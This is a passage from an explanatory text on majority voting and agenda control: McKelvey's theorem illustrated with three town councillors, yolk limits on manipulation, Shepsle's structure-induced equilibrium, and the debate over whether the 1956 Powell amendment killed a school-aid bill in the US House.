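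Plott and Merlob also checked whether the subcommittees behaved as the theory predicted, because a design that succeeds by accident may fail in a larger group or with other options. They report that the theory was largely accurate. This is strong evidence that the method works on people who take the structure as given, but weaker evidence that it works on members who can question it. Plott and Merlob suggest that keeping members uninformed may be a key to success. Members who are free to propose any option behave quite differently. In earlier experiments that Plott and Merlob cite, such committees tended to settle on the Condorcet winner.

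The administrator's plan in the example therefore works only if the final vote is limited to the two recommendations. If any member could move Y as an amendment at that point, the six who prefer it could adopt it.

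## McKelvey's theorem on majority voting with several issues

Plott and Merlob's administrator worked with a closed list of 15 options. Many decisions, such as budgets, treaties and joint statements, have no such list because they settle several questions at once and someone can nearly always propose a new version. In 1976 the American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that an agenda setter who can draw on all these versions can almost always lead a committee from any decision to any other, with a majority voting sincerely for each step.

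### Decisions as points

The proof uses the spatial model of voting, in which each issue is an axis and each option is a point. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces it to Black's work on committees. Suppose that three councillors are deciding how to change the budgets of a town's library and its parks. The option (5, 3) adds £5,000 to the library's budget and £3,000 to the parks', and a negative number means a cut. The councillors have these favourites:

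- A: (0, 0), no change to either budget
- B: (10, 0), more for the library only
- C: (5, 9), more for both, and most for the parks

Each councillor prefers whichever of two options is closer in a straight line to their favourite point. The distance from a favourite at (a, b) to an option at (x, y) is √((x − a)² + (y − b)²), so the three favourites are enough to predict every vote. This assumption about preferences is strong. It excludes a councillor who cares twice as much about the parks as about the library, and one who wants more for the parks only if the library gets nothing.

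If the library were the only issue, the median voter's favourite, an increase of 5, would beat every alternative. Miller explains that an option on a line can lose to proposals on only one of its two sides, but a second issue turns the line into a plane, where different majorities may want to move the same option in different directions. From (5, 3), A and B would accept less for the parks, A and C would accept moving some money from the library to the parks, and B and C would accept more for both the library and the parks.

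### Plott's condition for a stable point

A stable point is an option that no other option beats. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when one exists. If the number of voters is odd and no two share a favourite, the stable point must be one voter's favourite, and the other voters must pair off so that the favourites in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Their distances from the point do not matter.

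Suppose five voters have favourites at (5, 5), (0, 5), (8, 5), (5, 0) and (5, 9). The second and third lie directly left and right of (5, 5), and the last two lie directly below and above it. Any alternative to (5, 5) can attract at most one voter from each pair, so it gets at most two votes out of five. If the last voter's favourite moves from (5, 9) to (7, 9), that voter no longer lies directly opposite the one at (5, 0), and (6, 4.8) beats (5, 5) by three votes to two.

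With one issue and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite always meets the condition. With two issues, the condition requires an exact alignment that voters' opinions are unlikely to produce. Large electorates face the same problem. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends the condition to a continuous spread of voters, where the number who want to move the outcome in any range of directions must equal the number who want to move it in the opposite range. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1980), Fiorina and Shepsle describe the cases with an option that beats all others as having "measure zero", meaning that a random draw of preferences would have no chance of producing one.

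### A path that leaves everyone worse off

The three councillors' favourites do not meet Plott's condition, so every option, even a sensible compromise, loses to some other proposal. Suppose the current plan is (5, 3), which is about equally far from all three favourites. A chair proposes three replacements, one after another, and the councillors vote sincerely. The table gives each option's distance from each favourite.

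| Option | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Vote against the previous option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.83 | 5.83 | 6.00 | Starting point |
| (5, −2.8) | 5.73 | 5.73 | 11.80 | Wins with A and B |
| (−4.9, 2.7) | 5.59 | 15.14 | 11.73 | Wins with A and C |
| (15.4, 13.9) | 20.75 | 14.91 | 11.50 | Wins with B and C |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one. Yet the council ends up adding £15,400 to the library's budget and £13,900 to the parks', which is more than any councillor wanted for either. All three councillors are now farther from their favourites than they were at (5, 3), so (5, 3) would win unanimously if anyone proposed it again. The four options therefore form a majority cycle.

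The path works because each majority gains a little while the outvoted councillor loses a lot. The second vote moves the policy only 0.07 closer to C's favourite but 9.41 farther from B's. The next vote moves it 0.23 closer to B's favourite, at A's expense. The result of a majority vote depends only on how many members prefer a proposal, so one member's large loss cannot offset the majority's small gains.

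### How to find the next proposal

A median line is a line with no more than half of the favourites on either side of it. For the three councillors, each side of the triangle formed by their favourites is a median line. To make a proposal, the setter picks a median line, reflects the current option across it, and chooses a point slightly short of the reflection.

When the number of voters is odd, a proposal slightly short of the current option's mirror image across the line always wins. A voter whose favourite is on the line is equally far from the current option and its mirror image, so stopping slightly short makes the proposal closer than the current option to that voter and to every voter on the far side. Fewer than half of the voters are on the near side, so the others form a majority.

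The steps in the table follow this recipe:

1. The side from A to B is the horizontal axis, so the mirror image of (5, 3) is (5, −3). The chair proposes (5, −2.8).
2. The mirror image of that point across the side from A to C is about (−5.02, 2.77). The chair proposes (−4.9, 2.7).
3. The mirror image of that point across the side from B to C is about (15.58, 14.08). The chair proposes (15.4, 13.9).

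To move outward, the setter needs a median line with the current option and the centre of the group on the same side. The current option's mirror image across that line is then farther from the centre than the current option. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that such a line always exists when there is no stable point. The setter can therefore repeat the step as often as necessary.

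An agenda setter rarely wants an extreme result, but an extreme option can be a useful intermediate step, because an option far from everyone loses to almost anything closer in. Suppose A is the chair and wants no change to either budget. If A proposes (0, 0) against (5, 3), B and C vote it down. But if the council first replaces (5, 3) with (5, −2.8), which B supports to save on the parks, C is so unhappy with the parks cut that C joins A in voting for (0, 0). B then gets no extra money for the library.

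### The theorems of McKelvey and Schofield

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved the general result for voters who prefer whichever option is nearer to their ideal point. Suppose there are at least two issues and no stable point. Then for any two options X and Y, there is a finite series of options that starts at X and ends at Y, in which each beats the one before it by majority vote. A setter who knows all the preferences and faces sincere voters can obtain Y by putting that series to the vote. Majority cycles therefore extend to every option unless there is a stable point, in which case they cannot. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* emphasises that even a tiny departure from Plott's symmetry is enough to produce cycles that include every option.

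*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extends the result to preferences that are not measured by distance. Voters' preferences need only change gradually from one option to the next, and no two voters may have identical preferences over any small region. Under these conditions, a path generally connects almost any two options, and it can end at an option everyone likes less than some alternative, as the councillors' path did. The cycle can cover only part of the plane only if preferences along its edge meet extremely restrictive conditions. The proof also covers voting rules other than simple majority, such as weighted voting in which ties are impossible, as long as every division of the members into two sides makes one side the winner.

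The steps in McKelvey's paths can be large. The councillors' three steps have lengths of 5.8, 11.3 and 23.2, on a map where the favourites are only about 10 apart. A committee might refuse to consider such large changes. In *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, Schofield (1978) found conditions under which a committee with smooth preferences can move along a continuous curve, with a majority in favour of each small change. This is more directly relevant than McKelvey's result to a committee that revises a text clause by clause. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.

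The number of issues matters more for gradual movement than for jumps. Feld and colleagues conclude from Schofield's later work, without proving it, that a limit on the size of each change appears to stop a path from moving outward beyond some distance when there are only two issues, but not when there are more.

### What a setter would need

McKelvey's theorem shows that a path of majority votes exists, but it does not imply that a committee will follow it. An agenda setter who wants to use such a path needs several things that few chairs have.

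The agenda setter must know the members' preferences exactly. A setter who misjudges a councillor's favourite may place the proposal beyond the mirror image and lose the vote. The members must also be willing to vote for tiny improvements. In the councillors' first vote, the proposal brings the outcome only 0.10 closer to A's favourite and to B's, and if either thinks that gain is not worth a change, the path ends there.

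The rules must also let the setter put each new proposal against the previous winner. If the status quo, here (5, 3), is voted on last, as it normally is in a parliament, the winning plan must beat it directly, so no sequence of votes can get A to (0, 0). A can do no better than a plan close to (4.2, 0), which B narrowly prefers to (5, 3). A still gains from controlling the agenda, but the final vote limits the gain, as does announcing the full list of proposals in advance if members vote strategically.

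The length of the path is another obstacle, and Feld and colleagues measure it with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. If there is a stable point, all median lines meet there and the yolk is just that point. The yolk gets larger the farther the group is from having a stable point. For the three councillors, it is the largest circle that fits inside their triangle, with a radius of about 2.94 and a centre almost at (5, 3).

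A winning proposal can be at most two radii farther from the yolk's centre than the option it replaces. Starting near the centre, the councillors could therefore move at most about 5.9 outward in one vote, 11.8 in two and 17.7 in three. Their actual path reached 15.1. If the radius were 0.3, the same distance would take at least 26 votes. A setter can move a group towards its centre much more easily. Feld and colleagues show that two votes are enough to get from any status quo to any option closer to the centre, however small the yolk is.

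Limits on the size of amendments slow outward movement further. In one example, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may lie more than 6 from the current option. If the current option is 10 from the yolk's centre, the setter can reach a distance of at most 10.58 in one vote. If it is 30 from the centre, the maximum is 30.2.

How much this restricts a real setter depends on how large yolks usually are. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal Forces in Spatial Voting Games*, proved that with two issues and distance-based preferences, at least three quarters of the favourites lie outside the yolk. They expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion, and probably to shrink as a group grows. The three councillors are therefore unusually easy to manipulate. A chair of 21 people with varied views would probably need many more votes to move them as far from their centre,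 and would need to know far more about them.

These limits leave plenty of room for modest manipulation. A chair seldom wants a result that everyone hates, and may need only a vote or two, as A did, to get one that some members find reasonable.

### Committees that propose freely

In most committees any member can make a proposal, so no setter plans a path, and the theorem leaves open what the committee will do. If the current plan is (5, 3), many proposals would beat it, including (5, −2.8), but a member has to think of one and see a reason to propose it.

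Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, tested this in the laboratory. They gave committee members fixed preferences and compared the committees' choices with the predictions of models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When a stable point existed, it was consistently the best predictor. When there was none, the results were less scattered than some theories suggested. Committees playing for little money behaved considerably differently from those playing for more.

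The councillors' map suggests why a committee without a stable point might still stay near the centre. The options that beat the central plan, (5, 3), cover about 19 square units, less than half the area of the triangle formed by the favourites. The options that beat the extreme plan, (15.4, 13.9), cover about 740 square units, including the entire triangle. A member making random proposals would rarely find one that beats the central plan, but would easily find one that beats the extreme plan. John Ferejohn, Fiorina and Edward Packel used a similar idea to explain the experiments. They modelled a committee's decisions as a chance process and calculated how often each outcome should occur, given how hard it is to move from one option to another.

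*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reports an experiment that reused two sets of preferences from the 1978 study. Each committee made a series of decisions while its members' preferences stayed the same. Over the course of the experiment, the decisions moved away from the stable point. Whether a stable point existed made no noticeable difference to how the committees behaved.

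Both studies found that committees do not fall into disorder when there is no stable point, but they differ on how closely decisions follow a stable point when one exists. Members who decide repeatedly may learn to share the gains, so that someone who loses one round does better in the next, as happened when members returned favours in Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment. This explanation is only a guess, but if it is right, the spatial model's predictions work best for a group that meets once.

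Fiorina and Shepsle also give a reason not to expect too much of stable points. They describe four voters who rank five options as follows:

- Voter 1: P, Q, T, R, S
- Voter 2: Q, R, T, S, P
- Voter 3: R, S, T, P, Q
- Voter 4: S, P, T, Q, R

P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats S and S beats P, each by three votes to one. T ties two to two with each of the others, so it neither beats nor loses to any of them. If T is the status quo, the group keeps it. If the group starts anywhere else, no majority will ever vote to move to T, even though T is unbeaten.

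These results all concern committees whose members can act freely, so they do not conflict with Plott and Levine's evidence that a fixed agenda can steer a group. Fiorina and Shepsle imagine a committee whose decisions seem to follow no pattern until an observer notices that each one was the favourite option of the chair at the time.

### Why do legislatures look stable?

Legislatures decide on many issues at once, so Plott's condition should almost never hold for them. If bills simply followed majority preferences, one majority would pass a law and another would soon replace it. The economist Gordon Tullock asked in *Why so much stability* (1981) why this does not happen. He wrote that legislatures pass acts "with reasonable dispatch" and then leave them unchanged (quoted in LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should*, 2011). Grofman and Uhlaner likewise note that observers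 almost never see cyclical majorities and that they do not seem to cause groups much trouble.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a cycle is visible only if the group votes on all the options in it. The flying club's minutes, for instance, would not have shown that most members preferred another fleet. Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability*, distinguish cycles in preferences from cycles in votes. The rules can prevent a cycle in votes even when members' preferences form one.

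Kenneth Shepsle had developed this answer in 1979. A legislature divides its work among committees with separate responsibilities, and its rules restrict which amendments members may offer to a bill. If every proposal can change only one issue, the median voter result applies to each issue in turn. The rules can then make an outcome stable even though another option would beat it in a plain majority vote. Shepsle called this a "structure-induced equilibrium".

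Suppose the rules require the councillors to vote separately on the library and the parks. Their favourites for the library are 0, 5 and 10, so 5 wins. For the parks they are 0, 0 and 9, so 0 wins. The council adopts (5, 0), and no further proposal on either budget alone can get a majority. A and C would both prefer (4, 1), but it changes both budgets at once, so the rules don't allow a vote on it.

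The stable outcome depends on how the rules define an issue. Suppose instead that the council votes first on the total increase and then on how much more the library should get than the parks. The councillors' favourite totals are 0, 10 and 14, so 10 wins. Their favourite differences are 0, 10 and −4, so 0 wins. The council adds 5 to each budget and adopts (5, 5). Both procedures give a stable result without relying on strategic voting, but the parks get £5,000 under this one and nothing under the earlier one. A chair who chooses between them has agenda power even if every member can amend each figure freely.

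Fiorina and Shepsle see another weakness in this kind of stability. Losers can try to change the rules, move the decision to another body or change how members think about the question. In the council, A and C have a reason to abolish the ban on joint proposals, and as a majority they may be able to. The rules last only as long as members find them too much trouble to change or value them for other reasons, such as getting through the day's business.

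Rules that separate issues also depend on each bill covering a single issue. A member who attaches a second issue to a bill can break up the majority that supported the bill on the first.

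## The Powell amendment of 1956

In July 1956 the US House of Representatives voted on a bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat from Manhattan, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment and then defeated the amended bill. The political scientist William Riker argued that the amendment had destroyed a majority for school aid. His account made it the best-known of a handful of suspected killer amendments in American history, though other scholars doubt that the majority ever existed.

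### Three conditions and a cycle

A killer amendment is an amendment whose adoption defeats a bill that would have passed without it. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, consider a chamber that votes first on the amendment and then chooses between the winning version and the status quo. For the amendment to be a killer, three things must hold:

- The original bill would beat the status quo.
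- The amended bill would beat the original bill.
- The status quo would beat the amended bill.

If the original bill would lose to the status quo, the amendment does not cause its defeat. If the original bill would beat both the amended bill and the status quo, it is the Condorcet winner, and the chamber rejects the amendment. If the amended bill would beat the status quo, the amendment changes the new law but does not prevent it.

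When all three conditions hold, they form a majority cycle, because the original bill beats the status quo, the status quo beats the amended bill, and the amended bill beats the original. Finocchiaro and Jenkins illustrate it with three legislators:

- Legislator 1: original bill, status quo, amended bill
- Legislator 2: amended bill, original bill, status quo
- Legislator 3: status quo, amended bill, original bill

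Legislator 3 wants no bill at all and knows that the other two will pass the original, so legislator 3 moves the amendment. Legislator 2 prefers the amended version and votes sincerely, and the amendment passes by two votes to one. In the final vote, legislator 1 joins legislator 3 against the amended bill, and the status quo survives.

Legislator 2 can stop this by voting against the amendment, despite liking it. The original bill then passes with the votes of legislators 1 and 2, and legislator 2 gets their second choice instead of their last. Finocchiaro and Jenkins conclude that a bill's supporters can always defeat a killer amendment by voting strategically. Any successful killer amendment is therefore puzzling, because somebody in legislator 2's position must have failed to vote strategically.

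Legislator 3 does not need to control the order of votes, because the rules already put the status quo last. When majority preferences cycle among three options, sincere voters adopt whichever option enters last. Opponents can therefore use this seemingly neutral rule to defeat a bill by moving an amendment that creates a cycle, provided that the chair lets them. Majority leaders can prevent this by denying the amender the floor.

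### Why the amendment has to raise another issue

An amendment on the same issue as the bill cannot kill it if members vote sincerely and have single-peaked preferences. Suppose members disagree only about how much to spend on schools, the bill offers $400 million a year and the status quo is nothing. If a majority votes to raise the figure to $600 million, everyone in that majority prefers $600 million to $400 million and $400 million to nothing, so they will also vote for the amended bill. Cutting the figure to $200 million would not kill the bill either, since anyone who prefers $400 million to nothing also prefers $200 million to nothing.

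Opponents of any aid who look ahead could vote for $600 million, alongside members who really want it, in the hope that moderates will find that amount too high. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who studied two centuries of congressional votes, found little systematic evidence that this happens often.

Riker, who called this kind of political strategy "heresthetics", thought that the usual method was to add a second issue. Members who are about to lose on the bill's own issue look for another one that divides the majority opposing them. McKelvey's theorem explains why a second issue can have this effect, but not which issue a losing member should choose. In 1956 the issue that divided the Democrats was race.

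### The votes of 5 July 1956

Augustine B. Kelley of Pennsylvania introduced the bill, H.R. 7535. According to Congressional Archives' *H. R. 7535* (1956), it was meant to help states and local communities eliminate a national shortage of classrooms. Time magazine put the cost at $1.6 billion and the number of new schoolrooms at 300,000 over four years.

The House held four recorded votes on the bill that day.

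| Question, in order | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Share out the money according to the federal taxes collected in each state? | 168 | 250 |
| Adopt Powell's amendment? | 225 | 192 |
| Send the bill back, to substitute the Eisenhower administration's programme? | 158 | 262 |
| Pass the amended bill? | 194 | 224 |

The first three counts come from the roll-call database Voteview, in *84th Congress > House > Vote 121*, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* and *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*. Finocchiaro and Jenkins give the final count from the same series of roll calls.

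Both decisive votes were fairly close. If 17 of the 225 members who voted for Powell's amendment had voted against it, it would have failed by one vote. If 16 of the 224 who voted against the amended bill had supported it, it would have passed by two.

The vote on final passage is good evidence that most voting members preferred the status quo to the amended bill. No later House vote depended on it, so members had no tactical reason to vote against their preferences. The 225 votes for the amendment are harder to interpret. The amended bill did beat the original, but a member could vote for the amendment without wanting it. Only 194 members voted for the amended bill, so at least 31 of those who voted for Powell's amendment did not vote for the bill that contained it.

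No one can verify the remaining condition from the voting record, because the House never voted on the original bill against the status quo. Once a chamber adopts an amendment, it normally doesn't vote on the unamended text. Finocchiaro and Jenkins note that this problem affects nearly every suspected killer amendment.

Powell's proposal did not always defeat a bill in the House. In May 1960 he moved a similar amendment to another school construction bill. The House adopted it by 218 to 181 (Voteview, *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*) and then passed the amended bill. A report that July in Georgia Historic Newspapers (1960) describes how the measure then stalled before reaching a conference, where the two chambers reconcile their versions. Congressional leaders had planned to remove the amendment there. Some members may have accepted the amended bill because they expected this, in which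 case they did not treat the final House vote as the last step.

### Riker's three blocs

Riker explained the defeat by dividing the House into three blocs. Academe Blog's *Parsing the Paradoxical Nature of Politics* (2013), a popular summary of his argument, describes the Republicans as opposing federal aid in general but supporting integration. Northern Democrats wanted both. Southern Democrats, on Riker's account, wanted the aid but preferred no aid to aid on Powell's terms.

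| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

If no bloc has a majority alone but any two do together, these rankings produce the same cycle as those of the three legislators. Northern and southern Democrats would have passed the original bill. Northern Democrats and Republicans preferred the amended bill to the original, and southern Democrats and Republicans preferred no bill to the amended one.

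A map like the one for the three councillors shows how the second issue breaks up the majority. Let the horizontal axis stand for federal aid and the vertical axis for the pressure to desegregate that comes with it. The status quo is (0, 0), the original bill (1, 0) and the amended bill (1, 1). Invented favourites for the blocs could be (1, 1) for northern Democrats, (0.8, 0) for southern Democrats and (0, 0.7) for Republicans. Their distances from each option are then:

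| Bloc | No bill (0, 0) | Original bill (1, 0) | Amended bill (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Southern Democrats | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Republicans | 0.70 | 1.22 | 1.04 |

When the House votes only on aid, both groups of Democrats are on the same side. The amendment moves the bill up the vertical axis, on which the two groups are far apart. The southern Democrats are then slightly closer to no bill than to the amended bill, so they vote against it.

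Actual Republicans differed in their preferences, and Riker claimed that some opponents of school aid voted for the amendment to defeat the bill. On the map, an opponent who cares little about desegregation might have a favourite at (0, 0.2). This point is 1.02 from the original bill and 1.28 from the amended one, so a sincere vote would be against the amendment. But a member who foresees that the amended bill will fail has a good reason to vote for the amendment.

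On 5 July, a sincere Republican and a strategic one would both have voted for the amendment and then against the bill. The 31 or more members who supported the amendment but not the amended bill could have been either. If enough of the bill's opponents were strategic, a majority actually preferred the original bill to the amended one. The original bill would then have been the Condorcet winner, and its opponents would have defeated it by misrepresenting their preferences. If they were sincere, the House was in a real cycle, and a majority would have preferred something else whatever it chose.

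According to Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, Riker told the story in two ways. In one version he argued that there was either a natural cycle or strategic voting by opponents of aid, which had thwarted the majority. In the other he dropped the natural cycle, revised the claim about strategic voting and re-estimated how preferences were distributed in the House. Both versions depend on the original bill having had majority support.

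### Did the original bill have a majority?

Finocchiaro and Jenkins name Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers (1990), John Gilmour (2001) and Mackie as the most prominent critics of Riker's account. Their methods differ, but all three studies challenge Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats supported the school bill before Powell offered his amendment. Southern members might have opposed federal aid to schools for other reasons, or feared that federal money would eventually bring federal pressure to desegregate.

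If the critics are right, the southern Democrats' votes against the amended bill had little to do with the Powell amendment. They would have voted against the original bill too, it would have lost, and Riker's cycle would not have existed. There could still have been a majority for the amendment and a majority against the amended bill, so neither of the decisive roll calls can settle the dispute.

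The amended bill fell 16 votes short, but the original would have needed to gain more than 16 southern votes if some northern members who voted for the amended bill had refused to pay for segregated schools. Opinion from earlier in the year is only a limited guide to its chances. The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment* said the administration's school bill had "seemed destined for quick enactment", but that was Eisenhower's proposal, and on 5 July the House refused by 262 to 158 to substitute the administration's programme for Kelley's. The 158 votes in favour also suggest that some members opposed Kelley's bill because they wanted federal aid in another form, a position that does not fit neatly into Riker's three blocs.

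The most direct evidence comes from the Democrats' whip counts. Before an important House vote, whips ask members how they are likely to vote, and only party leaders see the results. In 2003 C. Lawrence Evans and three colleagues presented whip counts that earlier researchers had not been able to use. In one set of answers, members said how they were likely to vote on the school construction bill without Powell's amendment.

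Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that the count listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" for the bill to have passed easily. Evans and his colleagues concluded that there had been a voting cycle and that the amendment "did indeed kill the measure". Evans (2012), in *Archival Sources*, traces the Democratic counts for 1955 to 1961 to the papers of Carl Albert, then the Democratic whip, at the University of Oklahoma. Evans's *Whip Counts* describes an archive of more than 650 such counts.

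This evidence bears on the condition that the critics doubt. It also dates from before the decision, so nobody has to infer southern members' views of the original bill from their votes on a different one. But a member "leaning yes" could still have voted no, and members may tell their leaders what the leaders want to hear. A southerner who expected Powell's amendment to pass could safely promise to support the original bill, because he would not expect to have to keep the promise. A count of Democrats also cannot predict the result without an estimate of the Republican vote.

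Finocchiaro and Jenkins consider the whip count solid support for Riker. The count indicated an easy victory for the original bill, and a good many members would have to have answered insincerely for it to have lost. Krehbiel, Rivers and Gilmour raised their doubts before Evans and his colleagues presented the count. The original bill probably, though not certainly, had a majority.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins add a statistical test, using scores that place each member on a two-dimensional map based on the member's votes across many roll calls. Only the second dimension helped explain the vote on Powell's amendment, while both helped explain the vote on final passage. The scores correctly predicted 78.5 per cent of individual votes on the amendment and 86.7 per cent on the bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins expect a poorer fit on a killer amendment, because some members vote sincerely on it and others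 strategically.

The test supports Riker's idea that the amendment introduced a second issue and split the House along a new line. It is weaker evidence of strategic voting, since the scores may fit a vote badly for other reasons. Because the test uses only votes that took place, it cannot show how members would have voted on the original bill.

### Why would members who saw the danger vote for the amendment?

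If the original bill had a majority, the northern Democrats were in the position of legislator 2, and 17 more votes against the amendment would have saved the bill. They may have voted for the amendment because they did not know how the final vote would go. Finocchiaro and Jenkins doubt that such ignorance is common in Congress, where party leaders and senior colleagues pass on this information. The Democratic leaders had the whip count, so they at least had reason to think the original bill could pass.

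The other explanation is that members knew the amendment could sink the bill but could not defend a vote against it at home. A northern Democrat who opposed Powell's amendment would have gone on record as willing to fund schools that defied the Supreme Court on segregation. He would have had to explain to his constituents that the amended bill would fail, that the original would not, and that he had opposed the amendment to get schools built. Finocchiaro and Jenkins argue that members in this position vote sincerely to avoid losing their constituents' trust. They draw on *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (Jenkins and Munger 2003), which examines the political constraints that stop legislators from defeating such amendments. Race fits the explanation well because voters cared strongly about it and could easily understand a vote on it.

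The problem is worse when each member decides alone. Suppose a northern Democrat values the original bill at 100 points more than no bill, and would lose 5 points by seeming to vote for segregation. A strategic vote is then worth casting only if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of deciding the result. In a House of more than 400 voting members, the chance is usually much smaller. Seventeen members acting together could have saved the bill, but each would have seemed to vote for segregation.

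Voting strategically was politically risky for northern Democrats because the vote was public. House rules in the 1950s did not allow recorded votes on amendments in the Committee of the Whole, the form in which the House debates and amends most bills, but Powell's amendment went to a roll call, which recorded each member's vote. A secret ballot would have let northern Democrats vote strategically without having to explain themselves, but it would also have hidden from voters how their representatives voted.

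Mackie objects that the same issues came to a vote in 1957, and that the same members who had not voted strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did so that time. He thinks this "destroys" Riker's second version, in which constituents' irrational preferences kept members from voting strategically. The 1957 vote is strong evidence against the claim that no northern member could risk a strategic vote, but it does not show that the risk was the same in both years. Members faced an election in November 1956 but not in 1957. By 1957 they had also seen an amended school bill fail, and the committees that Eckel and Holt studied voted strategically more often once they had been through the same agenda before.

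The 1957 votes are also weak evidence for Riker's view that the House had a majority for unamended school aid in 1956. A supporter of desegregation has a strategic reason to vote against a desegregation amendment only if the bill has a chance without it, so the members Mackie cites presumably believed in 1957 that unamended school aid could win a majority. The evidence is weak because they were voting in a newly elected House.

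## The search for killer amendments in Congress

The dispute over the Powell amendment concerns a single bill and cannot show how often killer amendments succeed. For a long time nobody had counted. Scholars came across the known cases more or less by accident while reading congressional history, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins list five:

- The Wilmot Proviso would have banned slavery in any territory that the United States acquired from Mexico. Representative David Wilmot proposed it as an amendment to a bill funding the end of the Mexican War. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the House passed it but the Senate did not.
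- The Sumner amendment would have added civil rights protections to a bill granting amnesty to former Confederates. The collected works of Charles Sumner, a senator from Massachusetts, include the speeches he gave for it in 1872.
- The College of William and Mary amendment, also from the Reconstruction period after the Civil War, attached a racial question to a bill to fund a college in Virginia.
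- The DePew amendment, from the early twentieth century, attached federal oversight of elections to a proposal to let voters elect senators directly. Southern senators would not accept such oversight.
- The Powell amendment of 1956 is the fifth.

Jeffery Jenkins and Michael Munger, who documented the two Reconstruction cases in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, point out that race was the issue in every successful killer amendment then known. This fits the idea that such amendments work when members cannot explain a strategic vote to their constituents. But the five known cases are a poor sample because scholars found them by chance, and not all scholars accept that they were killer amendments.

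Unlike the Powell bill, the William and Mary bill came to a vote in its original form, two months after the amendment defeated it. Finocchiaro and Jenkins cite it as an exception.

### Seventy-six alleged killers

The first systematic study, Wilkerson's *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (1999), examined 76 amendments from the 103rd and 104th Congresses (1993 to 1996). According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, he chose them because members of Congress had identified them as killers.

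Wilkerson used archival sources to trace what happened to each bill. He could not attribute the defeat of any bill to the adoption of an alleged killer amendment.

He also looked for strategic voting with NOMINATE, the method behind the two-dimensional map of members that Finocchiaro and Jenkins used for the Powell vote. A member's position on the map roughly predicts how they would vote on an amendment if they considered only its content. Members who vote against this prediction, in the direction that would save or sink the bill, may be looking ahead to the final vote. Wilkerson found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare.

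This test can miss a small number of strategic votes. On the Powell amendment, the map mispredicted about 90 of 417 votes, and those errors could easily include the 17 strategic votes that would have been enough to save the bill. Earlier work by James Enelow and David Koehler, quoted by Bredereck and colleagues, had instead found that strategic voting does occur in Congress and that the way members use amendments encourages it.

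The 76 failures are weaker evidence about real killer amendments than the number suggests. Some of the 76 were probably never a danger to their bills, because calling an amendment a killer is a good way to persuade a bill's supporters to vote against it. Even if all of them were dangerous, their failure would not rule out a low success rate. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of defeating its bill, all 76 would fail about one time in five.

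Finocchiaro and Jenkins later listed every House bill since 1953 that failed on a recorded final vote after the House adopted an amendment to it by roll call. None dates from the 103rd or 104th Congress, the four years Wilkerson studied.

### From 134 defeated bills to five

Finocchiaro and Jenkins started with bills that died and looked for an amendment that might have caused the failure, rather than starting with amendments that members called killers. They used the political scientist David Rohde's database of every House roll call from 1953 to 2004 and matched each amendment to its bill.

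| Stage | Bills left |
|---|---|
| The House defeated the bill on a recorded final vote | 134 |
| The House had first adopted an amendment by roll call | 26 |
| The two votes involved the right dimensions of the map | 20 |
| The votes also passed the tests of fit and direction | 8 |
| The history of the bill supported the explanation | 5 |

These figures come from their 2006 working paper, a draft of the article they published in 2008. "Bills" here includes 39 joint and concurrent resolutions.

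The third stage relies on the argument that a killer amendment has to introduce a second issue. For each vote, Finocchiaro and Jenkins tested whether a member's position on each dimension of the map helped to predict the member's vote. They kept a bill if both dimensions mattered in the final vote and at least one mattered in the vote on the amendment. Six bills failed this test. For three, the final vote depended only on the first dimension, so the amendment had probably made the bill stronger or weaker on a single scale. For the other three, neither dimension helped to predict the vote on the amendment, in two cases because that vote was almost unanimous.

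In the fourth stage, Finocchiaro and Jenkins first asked whether the map predicted the final vote better than the vote on the amendment, as it should if some members had voted strategically on the amendment. They then compared the directions in which the two votes divided the House, using for each vote the straight line across the map that best separates the yes votes from the no votes. If the two lines are almost parallel, the same members opposed each other both times, but if they cross at a wide angle, the amendment split the House differently from the bill.

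A forestry bill from the 105th Congress shows why Finocchiaro and Jenkins needed both tests. The House added a ban on funding for road building by 200 votes to 187, then defeated the bill by 201 to 181. The map fitted the final vote better, as expected with a killer amendment, but the lines for the two votes had almost the same angle, so Finocchiaro and Jenkins rejected it as a killer amendment. They required a difference of at least roughly 20 to 25 degrees, and the lines for the Powell amendment differed by about 30.

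They did not apply these standards mechanically. Only the Powell amendment met all of them clearly enough to be rated "likely". They rated seven more bills "possible", including some for which the map fitted the amendment slightly better than the bill.

### The history of the seven possible cases

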